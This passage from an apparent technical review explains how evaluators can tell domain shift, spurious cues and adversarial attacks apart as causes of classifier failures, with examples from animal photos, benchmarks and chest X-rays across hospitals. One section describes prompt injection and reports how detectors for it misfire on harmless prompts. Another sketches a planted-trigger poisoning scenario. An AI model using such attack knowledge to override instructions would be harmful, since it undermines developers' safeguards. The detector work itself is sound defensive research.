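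The alterations must therefore have contained something that also helps to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*, meaning that they predict the label but a small alteration can reverse them. They resemble spurious cues in that the model relies on them and people would not. However, a faint texture could be a spurious cue left by the camera or a real property of cat fur that people don't notice. The experiment can't show which, because the test images come from the same collection as the training images.

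Not all attacks use such features. Crawford and colleagues wanted to separate those that do from those that exploit an accident of one network's training. They trained four more networks on the same data, starting from different random numbers. If an attack uses features of the data, the other networks should have learned them too, and the altered image should look different to them as well. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of the four networks' class probabilities. The measure is

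$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\bigl(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x+\delta)\bigr)}{\rho},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\rho$ is its average value for ordinary pairs of images from the two classes in question. A value near 1 means that the other networks see as much difference between the original and the altered cat as between a typical cat and a typical ship. A value near 0 means that the attack exploits a quirk of the network it was made for.

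The balance depends on how strong the attack is. In the table, successful attacks with a value below 0.10 count as quirks. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss.

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Quirks, ordinary training | Quirks, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
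| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Very small alterations mostly exploit quirks, while larger ones almost always affect the other networks too. SAM reduces the share of quirks, but the alteration needed to change the features of the data stays about the same size. So a remedy may work against one kind of attack but do little against the other.

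Crawford and colleagues also checked whether the two kinds of attack survive random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The networks had seen such changes during training, so the features they learned should mostly survive them. After these changes, 95% of the images altered by an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label. Of the images altered by attacks designed to fool only one network, 4% kept the attacker's label and 86% returned to the correct one. When the researchers used these single-network attacks to repeat the experiment with wrong-looking labels, the new networks scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

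Evaluators can flip and crop a suspect image as a quick check. If this restores the right answer, the attack probably exploited a quirk of that network. But the result depends on which random changes the developers applied to images in training and how strong those changes were. The main experiments covered one type of network on two collections of small images. Crawford and colleagues expect the retraining test to fail when networks trained on the same data turn out very differently. They also think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum, so a cut-off such as 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary.

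A bigger limitation for diagnosing dataset bias is that all the retrained networks learn from the same data, so they will share a spurious cue just as they share a legitimate feature. To tell the two apart, evaluators would have to train a network on a different collection of the same animals or change the suspected cue directly.

### Explanations that do not need a cue

Other researchers think that the explanation lies mainly in how networks store what they have learned. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. It can do so by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. In ordinary inputs only a few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can activate many overlapping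 features slightly. If feature $i$ overlaps with a target feature by $c_i$ and the attacker raises it by $a_i$, the target appears to rise by

$$\sum_i a_i c_i.$$

With 50 features, overlaps of 0.1 and increases of 0.1, each contributes only 0.01, but together they add 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. The less often each feature was active, the more features the networks fit into those numbers, and the easier they generally were to attack. Conversely, training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

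Gorton and Lewis could show only the second effect in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in such a network. They could not measure superposition directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on networks trained to resist attacks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as the hypothesis predicts, but FGSM, a simpler, single-step attack, raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be one cause among several.

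Superposition might also explain the experiment with wrong-looking labels. If an attack activates a mixture of features that are each useful for ordinary images, a network trained on attacked images could learn those features from them. Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between retrained networks, since networks that learn from the same data may arrange their features in similar ways. If so, an attack can succeed even though every feature it uses is legitimate, and there is no cue to remove from the data.

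Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. Most of the images that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence look like noise to a person. Because each class fills so much of the space of possible images, any picture lies close to every class, and a small change is enough to move it into a wrong one. Across 18 networks, those whose classes varied in fewer directions were harder to attack, as the theory predicts. This correlation does not rule out the other explanations.

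Whichever account is correct, nearly all standard networks are easy to attack. An evaluator who successfully attacks the failing model therefore learns very little about the target data. The result shows that someone could have fooled the model, but not that anyone did or that the model relies on a spurious cue.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Detectors can have a dataset bias of their own. A *prompt injection* is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a language model, and many applications use a separate classifier to block such text before it reaches the model. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven of these detectors. The best one they trained themselves had an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts there.

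The same detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, selected because they mention topics such as security or system instructions. It also flagged 48% of another 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Both sets were meant to stress the detector, so these rates do not estimate how often it would block ordinary users. Mislabelled prompts are an unlikely explanation, because two people who each checked a sample of 200 disagreed about only one.

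A different threshold would not solve the problem. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. In one training run, the detector made high-confidence errors on 32% of all the harmless stress-test prompts, giving each an attack probability of at least 0.9.

Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors learned words and formats that often accompany attacks, but they have not tested this directly. Some evidence comes from a simple list of suspicious phrases, which flagged 23% of the harmless stress-test prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the held-out data. When the researchers added harmless lookalikes to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts written for the test but remained common on those from public collections.

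An ordinary change of subject can have the same effect. A detector based on word counts flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, but hardly any medical, financial or programming texts. If a company opened its assistant to law firms, such a detector might flag many harmless prompts, making a domain shift look like a wave of attacks. Reading a random sample of the flagged prompts would probably reveal the mistake.

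### Planted cues

Attackers can also act before training. Suppose a smuggler uploads hundreds of photographs of tortoises with a small yellow sticker on the shell and the label "dog", and a developer later collects them from the web. The classifier may learn to associate the sticker with "dog", and the smuggler can then make it misclassify any tortoise by adding a sticker. The classifier could also learn this association by accident, if its training data includes photographs from a dog shelter that puts yellow stickers on its cages.

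Either way, the classifier does well on held-out photographs, and removing the sticker from a tortoise restores the right answer. Tests that change the cue can show that the classifier relies on it, but not whether anyone intended this. To find that out, evaluators need to know who supplied the training photographs with stickers and who is sending such photographs now.

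## Designing an experiment that separates the causes

A classifier may rely on a spurious cue, do worse at a new site and be easy to attack, all at once. Because the causes may make one another worse, testing them one at a time cannot show how much each contributes. A crossed design also tests them in combination, which makes it possible to separate their contributions.

### The twelve combinations

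To test the animal classifier, evaluators need photographs with the background cue intact and photographs with it broken, from both the old site and the new one. In the intact set, the animals stand on their usual backgrounds as often as in the source data, and in the broken set, each species stands on every background equally often. These proportions must be the same at both sites, or a weaker cue at the new site will look like an effect of the site itself.

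Evaluators then test three versions of every photograph: unaltered, with random changes, and with adversarial changes of the same size. This gives twelve accuracies. The values below are invented.

| Site | Cue | Unaltered | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Intact | 90% | 89% | 62% |
| Old | Broken | 70% | 69% | 42% |
| New | Intact | 82% | 80% | 53% |
| New | Broken | 50% | 48% | 21% |

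Random changes lower the classifier's score by one or two points, and the attack lowers it by another 27 in every row, so in this example the attack's effect does not depend on the site or the cue. If the attack lowered the score by 27 points where the cue is intact and by far less where it is broken, it would probably work by changing the cue.

This comparison works only if the attack is fairly weak. A strong attack can reduce accuracy to zero in every row, as PGD did to Yun and colleagues' classifier. Accuracy would then fall by 89 points in the top row and 48 in the bottom row simply because it started at those values and cannot go below zero. Trying several attack strengths is safer.

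The photographs from the new site should come from staff or other trusted people, since any that an attacker had altered would make the site's effect look larger than it is. The last column shows only what an attacker could do to the classifier, not whether anyone attacked the target data.

### Why each model needs its own attack

The three versions should come from the same photographs, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose random changes lower accuracy from 90% to 88% on 400 photographs, because 12 answers go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The standard error of this drop is 1.0 point. With a separate set of 400 photographs for each version, it would be 2.2 points, and the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

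Evaluators also have to rerun the attack on every model they test, including a repaired version of the same model. An attack searches for an image that fools one particular model, and for another model that image may be just an unusual picture. For example, the makers of ImageNet-A kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored close to chance. Among the more accurate ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet went with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. A team that replaced ResNet-50 with a slightly better classifier would see a large improvement on ImageNet-A, but the new classifier might be just as easy to attack.

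Even a fresh attack may be too weak. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that evaluations often overestimate how well models resist attacks. They test models with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest an overestimate.

### Interaction and sample size

The accuracies for unaltered photographs are the same as in the example of Shapley attribution. The new site alone costs 8 points, the broken cue alone costs 20 and both together cost 40, so 12 points come from the *interaction* between them. Let $A_{dc}$ be the accuracy, with $d=1$ for the new site and $c=1$ for a broken cue. Then

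$$I=(A_{00}-A_{11})-(A_{00}-A_{10})-(A_{00}-A_{01})=A_{10}+A_{01}-A_{00}-A_{11},$$

which is $82+70-90-50=12$ points. With 400 independent photographs in each of the four cells, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10+0.82\times0.18+0.70\times0.30+0.50\times0.50}{400}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.698}{400}}\approx0.042,$$

or 4.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 points, so there probably is an interaction, but its size is very uncertain. The separate effects are more precise, with standard errors of 2.4 points for the site and 2.7 for the cue, because each compares only two accuracies.

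To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size $I$ at the usual 5% level, evaluators need about

$$n\approx\frac{0.698\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{I^2}\approx\frac{5.5}{I^2}$$

photographs per cell. That is about 380 for an interaction of 12 points, 1,500 for 6 points and 6,100 for 3 points. An experiment that is large enough to measure the separate effects may therefore be much too small to show whether they interact.

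The smallest cell most limits how precisely evaluators can estimate the interaction. If the old site has only 30 photographs with a broken cue, the standard error of the interaction is at least 8.4 points, however many photographs the other cells have. Evaluators should therefore focus on collecting more photographs of the rarest combination.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The error rates in the four cells are 10%, 18%, 30% and 50%. The new site alone multiplies the error rate by 1.8 and the broken cue alone multiplies it by 3, so together they might be expected to multiply it by 5.4, to 54%, which is slightly above the actual 50%. The two causes therefore make each other worse when measured in percentage points but not in ratios. The extra 12 points are real errors and matter when deciding what to repair, but they don't prove that the classifier relies more on the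 cue at the new site.

Two levels of each cause may also be too few. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the shift becomes only slightly stronger. Artificial data make it easy to test more levels. For example, *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) fixes a reliable feature's agreement with the label at 80% and varies how often a spurious cue agrees with the label and how noisy the features are.

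### Experiments with several shifts at once

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, used image collections that record several attributes of every picture. One of them, dSprites, contains computer-drawn squares, ellipses and hearts in three colours and three sizes, on backgrounds of three colours. That makes 81 combinations, and the test set contains all of them equally often. The model has to name the shape. The researchers changed the training set in one or more of three ways:

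- **Spurious correlation:** almost all squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, with 1% of exceptions.
- **Low-data drift:** some values of an attribute are rare, for example red objects.
- **Unseen data:** some values are missing from the training set, for example blue objects.

To combine shifts, the researchers applied each one to a different attribute. For example, object colour may predict shape in a training set that also has no purple backgrounds. Each of five datasets gave 9 settings with one shift and 24 with two or three. Three real-world datasets, whose shifts the researchers did not control, brought the total to 168 pairs of source and target data. They compared 26 methods on these pairs and analysed more than 100,000 models.

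The three shifts come from Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, who had compared 19 methods on them separately and trained more than 85,000 models. For a label $y$ and another attribute $a$,

$$P(y)=\sum_a P(y\mid a)\,P(a).$$

A spurious correlation changes $P(y\mid a)$, while low-data drift and unseen data change $P(a)$. Any shift in the joint distribution of $y$ and $a$ is a change in one or both of these.

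Jeon's team found that combined shifts did more harm on average than single ones, but that the hardest shift in a combination tended to account for most of the harm. Spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than low-data drift and unseen data together, and adding either of those to it made almost no further difference.

One reason may be that accuracy had little further to fall. A classifier that relied entirely on the object's colour would get a third of the dSprites test right, which is no better than guessing. A missing background colour could hardly lower that score, so the interaction would be negative, whereas in the animal example it was positive, at 12 points. A second cause that adds nothing to a drop may therefore still be harmful, and its effect may appear only after someone fixes the first.

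This comparison relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, because the other collections could not supply training sets of the same size for every shift. In Shapes3D, another set of computer-drawn objects, the training sets had 65 images for spurious correlation and 624 for low-data drift, so a comparison would have confounded the shift with the amount of data. Jeon and colleagues also note that they cannot balance unrecorded attributes in real photographs. Their experiment includes no attacked images, and it varies the training data while keeping the test fixed. An evaluator with one failing model has to vary the test data instead.

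The results may not apply to other attributes either. Wiles and colleagues found that every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name the colour of dSprites objects with unseen shapes, but not when it was to name the shape of objects with unseen colours. For models that take instructions, the prompt can matter as much as the shift. Jeon's team tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, on dSprites with three prompts, and its accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%. Evaluators should therefore use the same prompt in every cell.

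### How to fill the rare combinations

The combinations that matter most, such as polar bears on grass, are often the hardest to find. The easiest remedy is to resample existing data, as Sheng and colleagues did to control how strongly an attribute predicts the label. But resampling adds no new photographs, so drawing 400 times from 18 photographs of animals on grass at night still gives only 18 photographs' worth of evidence. Discarding examples from the common combinations avoids repetition but leaves less data. The balanced test set that Jeon's team used for DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, has only 80 images, five for each of 16 combinations.

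Photographing the same kinds of animals in new settings gives evaluators the most control, but it is slow and expensive. Web searches are faster, but for unusual combinations they often return pictures without the right object or setting.

*Style transfer* gives one picture the colours and textures of another while keeping its subject recognisable. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) applied 20 styles to the pictures in every class of 12 image collections. Each collection has 20 classes, which makes 400 combinations of class and style per collection and 4,800 in all. Because every class appears in every style, experimenters can choose how strongly the two are correlated in the training data.

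Mussard's team would prefer natural variation, but the sources of that variation are usually unknown or impossible to control. They argue that style transfer imitates some natural changes, such as different seasons in aerial photographs. In animal photographs, however, it also changes the animal's texture, so it is a poor way to test for reliance on the background alone.

### Unwanted changes in generated images

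Image generators can produce almost any combination, but they often change other things as well. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate photographs of a plate in the grass. An ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right. The main problem was the lack of food on the plates, not the grass. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, whereas the generated plates were nearly all empty.

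To match ImageNet more closely, the researchers used *textual inversion*, which leaves the image generator unchanged and searches for an artificial "word" that makes it reproduce the training pictures of a class as well as possible. They learned one word for each ImageNet class and used it in the prompt instead of the class name. With these images, accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in the grass and 6% for empty plates.

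| | Ordinary setting | In the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Plates that match ImageNet | 90% | 75% |
| Empty plates | 6% | 2% |

Grass alone causes a 15-point drop and emptiness alone an 84-point drop, but together they cause an 88-point drop, so the interaction is −11 points. The comparison is approximate because the 2% comes from the ordinary class-name prompt, but emptiness clearly explains most of the failure. The researchers also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's answers supported this explanation.

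Their work suggests several checks for generated images:

1. Generate pictures without the intended change and test the model on them. If accuracy is already lower than on real pictures, the generator has introduced another difference.
2. Filter out pictures that lack the object or the intended setting. The researchers used CLIP to compare each picture with a description of the object and a description of the setting. About 93% of the pictures without an intended change passed, compared with 60% of those "in the water".
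3. Ask people to check the results. Crowd workers found the right object and setting in the filtered pictures more often than in pictures from a web search.
4. Take a few real photographs of the combinations that gave the most surprising results.

Filtering can distort the results. CLIP may reject the pictures in which the object is hardest to recognise, which the failing model may also tend to misclassify. If so, the model's accuracy on the remaining pictures will be too high. People should therefore check a sample of the rejected pictures as well as the accepted ones. They should also look for unintended differences, since a picture of an empty plate in the grass passes any test for "plate" and "grass".

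### Testing a diagnosis by repair

Another way to test a diagnosis is to apply the remedy for one cause and measure how much accuracy recovers. In the animal example, perfectly repairing the cue would raise accuracy at the new site from 50% to 82%, a gain of 32 points. Perfectly adapting to the site would raise it to 70%, a gain of 20. The gains add up to 52 points, more than the 40-point drop, because each includes the same 12 points of interaction. A repair that recovers 32 of the 40 points therefore does not show that its cause was responsible for 80% of the drop.

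A better test is to measure all four cells again after the repair. The table shows some invented outcomes.

| Site and cue | Before | Model ignores the cue | Model adapts to the site | Model makes 40% fewer errors everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, intact | 90% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| New, intact | 82% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Old, broken | 70% | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| New, broken | 50% | 79% | 68% | 70% |

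An evaluator needs the other rows as well as the bottom one to distinguish adaptation to the site from a general improvement. A model that has stopped using the cue does about equally well with the cue intact and broken, while one that has adapted to the site still loses about 20 points when the cue is broken.

Which repair works best can also hint at the kind of shift. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained one part of a network on a small set of labelled target examples and left the rest unchanged. Retraining the first layers worked best for blurred or noisy images, the middle layers for new subgroups of the same classes, and the last layer for spurious correlations. On satellite images from other regions and years, retraining the last three attention blocks raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, but retraining the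 first layer raised it only to 36.0%.

An evaluator could retrain each part of the model in turn and see which helps most. But Lee and colleagues started from known shifts, and inferring an unknown shift from the part that helps most is weaker evidence. Retraining the last layer also worked best when they had systematically swapped the labels, so this result does not distinguish a spurious cue from a change in how people label the data.

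Testing repairs can still reveal differences that the inputs alone cannot. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates pairs of shifts that change the recorded inputs in exactly the same way. The model should keep using a certain variable under one shift, but should ignore it under the other if that shift is large. A method that used only the inputs to choose between a model with the variable and one without it could not tell the shifts apart, and its error fell between those of the two models. With some labelled target data, evaluators could test both models and see which does better.

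### Repairs that make another problem worse

A failed repair does not always mean that the diagnosis was wrong. *Adversarial training*, the most common defence against attacks, adds attacked examples to the training data, and it can make a model rely more on a spurious cue. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model whose features have weights $w_i$. An attacker whose changes have a total size of at most $\epsilon$, measured as ordinary distance, can move the score by

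$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the model puts a weight of 1 on the animal and none on the background, the attacker can move the score by $\epsilon$. If it puts 0.5 on each, the attacker can move the score by only $0.71\,\epsilon$. Adversarial training therefore rewards the model for using the background too. If the limit applies to each pixel value instead of the total change, the attacker can move the score by $\epsilon$ in both cases. Spreading the weights then helps only if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the animal feature.

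In tests on five benchmarks, 20 adversarially trained image classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did. The effect was stronger for models trained against attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also found a trade-off between resistance to attacks and resistance to natural shifts among models of the same design.

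Suppose a team suspects an attack and retrains the animal classifier in this way. The new model may resist the attack but do worse wherever the cue is broken, so the total score hardly changes. The team might then wrongly conclude there was no attack. Separate results for each cell would show both changes.

### Do repairs carry over from one cause to another?

A repair identifies a cause only if it helps more against that cause than against the others. Jeon's team found that methods that improved accuracy under one shift tended to improve it under others, even when they were designed for a particular shift. This conflicts with the results of *OoD-Bench*, where no method reliably helped with both kinds of shift.

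In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared four remedies on language inference, question answering and images of handwritten digits. They added a second dataset, added altered copies of the training examples, trained the model to discount known biases, or filtered out the 90% of examples that simple classifiers found easiest. The first three mostly improved accuracy on new datasets and on altered inputs, though the gains on altered inputs were often small. In question answering, for example, adding a second dataset raised accuracy on new datasets from 32.9% to 42.7%, but on altered questions only from 59.5% to 61.0%.

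Filtering had more mixed effects. The table shows average accuracy on language inference for models trained on SNLI.

| Training | SNLI test | HANS | Seven other tests | Altered SNLI inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 46.1% | 68.4% | 79.7% |
| Second dataset | 87.8% | 50.8% | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| Altered copies | 87.2% | 50.7% | 68.5% | 80.0% |
| Discounting biases | 81.8% | 51.2% | 68.6% | 80.1% |
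| Filtering | 62.6% | 59.6% | 68.4% | 64.3% |

Gokhale and colleagues report that filtering raised average accuracy on new datasets from 61.7% to 65.8%. All of the gain came from HANS, the test that breaks the link between word overlap and the label, while the average on the other seven tests did not change. This suggests that the original failure came more from reliance on a cue than from a general difficulty with new text.

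They also conclude that filtering makes models less robust to attacks. The evidence for this is weak in language inference. Filtering lowered accuracy on altered inputs by 15 points, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI inputs by 27, so the alterations did no extra harm to the filtered model. The alterations were also fixed in advance. An attack that searched against each model needed an average of 51.1 queries to fool the filtered model, only slightly fewer than the 53.6 it needed for the ordinary one. The evidence is stronger for the digits, where the filtered model did worse under all ten attacks even though its accuracy on ordinary inputs was only three points lower.

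Taori and colleagues found much less carry-over. They argue that a comparison should first allow for how accurate each model is on ordinary data. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, the second is slightly better on the new data, but perhaps only because it is better in general. They define *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\bigr),$$

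where $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new data that one would expect from a standard model with the same accuracy on the old data. They then asked whether models that resisted artificial changes also had high effective robustness on ImageNet-v2. The correlation was 0.24 for changes such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for attacks.

These correlations are weak partly because effective robustness on ImageNet-v2 differed by only a few points between models, which left little to predict. But comparisons with other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. The main exception was training on much more data, which sometimes helped with several natural shifts. Adversarially trained models also had positive effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames, which resemble the small alterations used in their training. On one of the two video tests, though, adversarially trained ResNet-50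 models scored 8.5 points lower on average than the standard version.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Jeon's team compared each method's accuracy with that of a plain ResNet-18, so a method that makes the model better in general will seem to help against every shift. Methods that train on randomly altered images improved accuracy even when there was no shift. The experiments also used different data. Jeon's team built most of their shifts by selecting images from the same collections and often trained on a few hundred images or fewer, while Taori's team tested already trained ImageNet classifiers on separately collected photographs.

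Even in the experiment by Jeon's team, the benefit of training on altered images did not always carry over to real-world data. When trained from scratch, a plain ResNet-18 scored 53.9% on the three real-world datasets, while the four methods that use altered images scored between 48.8% and 52.2%. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the same methods did help, scoring 66.5% to 70.3% compared with 61.6% for the plain network.

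Evaluators who use a repair as a diagnosis therefore need a control. If they retrain on photographs from the new site, they should also retrain a second model on the same number of extra photographs from the old site. If they filter the training data, they should compare the result with a random sample of the same size, as Gokhale's team did for the digits. Models trained on those random samples were more accurate on new datasets than models trained on the filtered data, so having less data did not fully explain the loss. A repair that outperforms its control, and does so only in the cells where the suspected cause is present, is good evidence for that cause. It still cannot separate causes that the same repair would fix, such as two cues that always appear together.

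## Diagnosing failures on medical images from other hospitals

A network that reads chest X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training data often does worse at other hospitals. The other hospital may have different patients and machines (domain shift). The network may have learned to recognise where an image came from, because the source was correlated with the disease in its training data (dataset bias). Or somebody may have altered the images to cause errors (an adversarial attack). Researchers have studied all three causes in medical imaging, though rarely in the same experiment.

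Most of these studies report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Scores that depend on disease rates and thresholds

Hospitals differ in how common a disease is, and this alone can lower some scores. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a network at Mount Sinai and set its threshold so that it caught 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of the images it flagged showed pneumonia, but at NIH only 1.4% did.

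The share of the network's pneumonia flags that are correct (the *precision*) falls when pneumonia is rarer, just as an attack detector's precision falls when attacks are rarer. The network flagged 57% of Mount Sinai's images without pneumonia. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but NIH's lower rate of pneumonia, its precision would have been 2.0%, so the lower rate of pneumonia explains nearly all of the fall. The same effect may explain part of the losses in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where a measure based on precision fell by up to 0.411 on outside data and the AUC fell less.

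A threshold can also stop working while the model still ranks images well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC on eight findings fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. But with the threshold set at NIH, that network caught 42% of oedema cases at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford. A new threshold might fix much of that drop without retraining.

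The same network's AUC on ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels were cleaner. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. With cleaner labels, a network could score higher at a new hospital even if it had lost some of its skill there.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues trained one network on data from NIH, one on data from Mount Sinai and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC at each hospital system.

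| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network from Mount Sinai scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at its own hospital. But the network trained at NIH reached only 0.750 there, 0.033 more than the Mount Sinai network, so NIH's images or labels may be harder to get right. The NIH network scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and 0.107 below the local network. Comparing an outside network with a local one on the same images helps control for difficulty, although here the networks also had different amounts of training data. The Indiana results are weak evidence about the single-hospital networks, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the scores are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

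The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a test that pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled test is easier because it includes many comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network can get those right by recognising the hospital. This network seems to have lost the most in Indiana when its score there, 0.815, is compared with its pooled score, but 0.815 is higher than its score on either hospital alone.

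A formula shows how much this helps. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that do. A model that knows only the hospital has

$$\text{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

In the pooled test, $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital system. Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes from a flawed comparison. The network did no worse in Indiana than within either of its own hospitals.

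### How disease rates turn scanner style into a cue

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Erasing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

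Scanner style is normally a harmless property of a domain. It becomes a spurious cue when developers pool hospitals with different disease rates. Let $\pi_h$ be the disease rate at hospital $h$, and suppose that the signs in the lungs mean the same at every hospital. The best possible prediction for an image from the pooled data then satisfies

$$\log\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{no disease}\mid\text{image})}=\log\frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}+\log\frac{P(\text{lung signs}\mid\text{disease})}{P(\text{lung signs}\mid\text{no disease})}.$$

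The first term on the right depends only on the hospital. With pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, it makes the odds of pneumonia 43 times higher for an image in Mount Sinai's style than for one in NIH's style, even if the lungs look identical. Training pushes the network to learn this term because it improves predictions on the pooled data.

At a third hospital, the amount the network adds to a score for image style is no longer justified. If every image there has the same style, the network adds the same amount to every score, which shifts the scores relative to the threshold but doesn't change the AUC. The AUC falls if styles vary within the new hospital. For example, if one of its two scanners produces images that look like Mount Sinai's, healthy patients on that scanner may rank above sick patients on the other.

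To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied the rate at each hospital. The "hospital alone" column is calculated with the formula above, assuming the test images had the same rates as the training cohort.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
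|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that networks use the source of an image when disease rates differ between hospitals. It is less certain that this made them worse in Indiana, again because Indiana had only 39 cases. Changing the rates also changed where the pneumonia examples came from. In the first cohort, 99% of them were from Mount Sinai, so the network trained on less varied examples.

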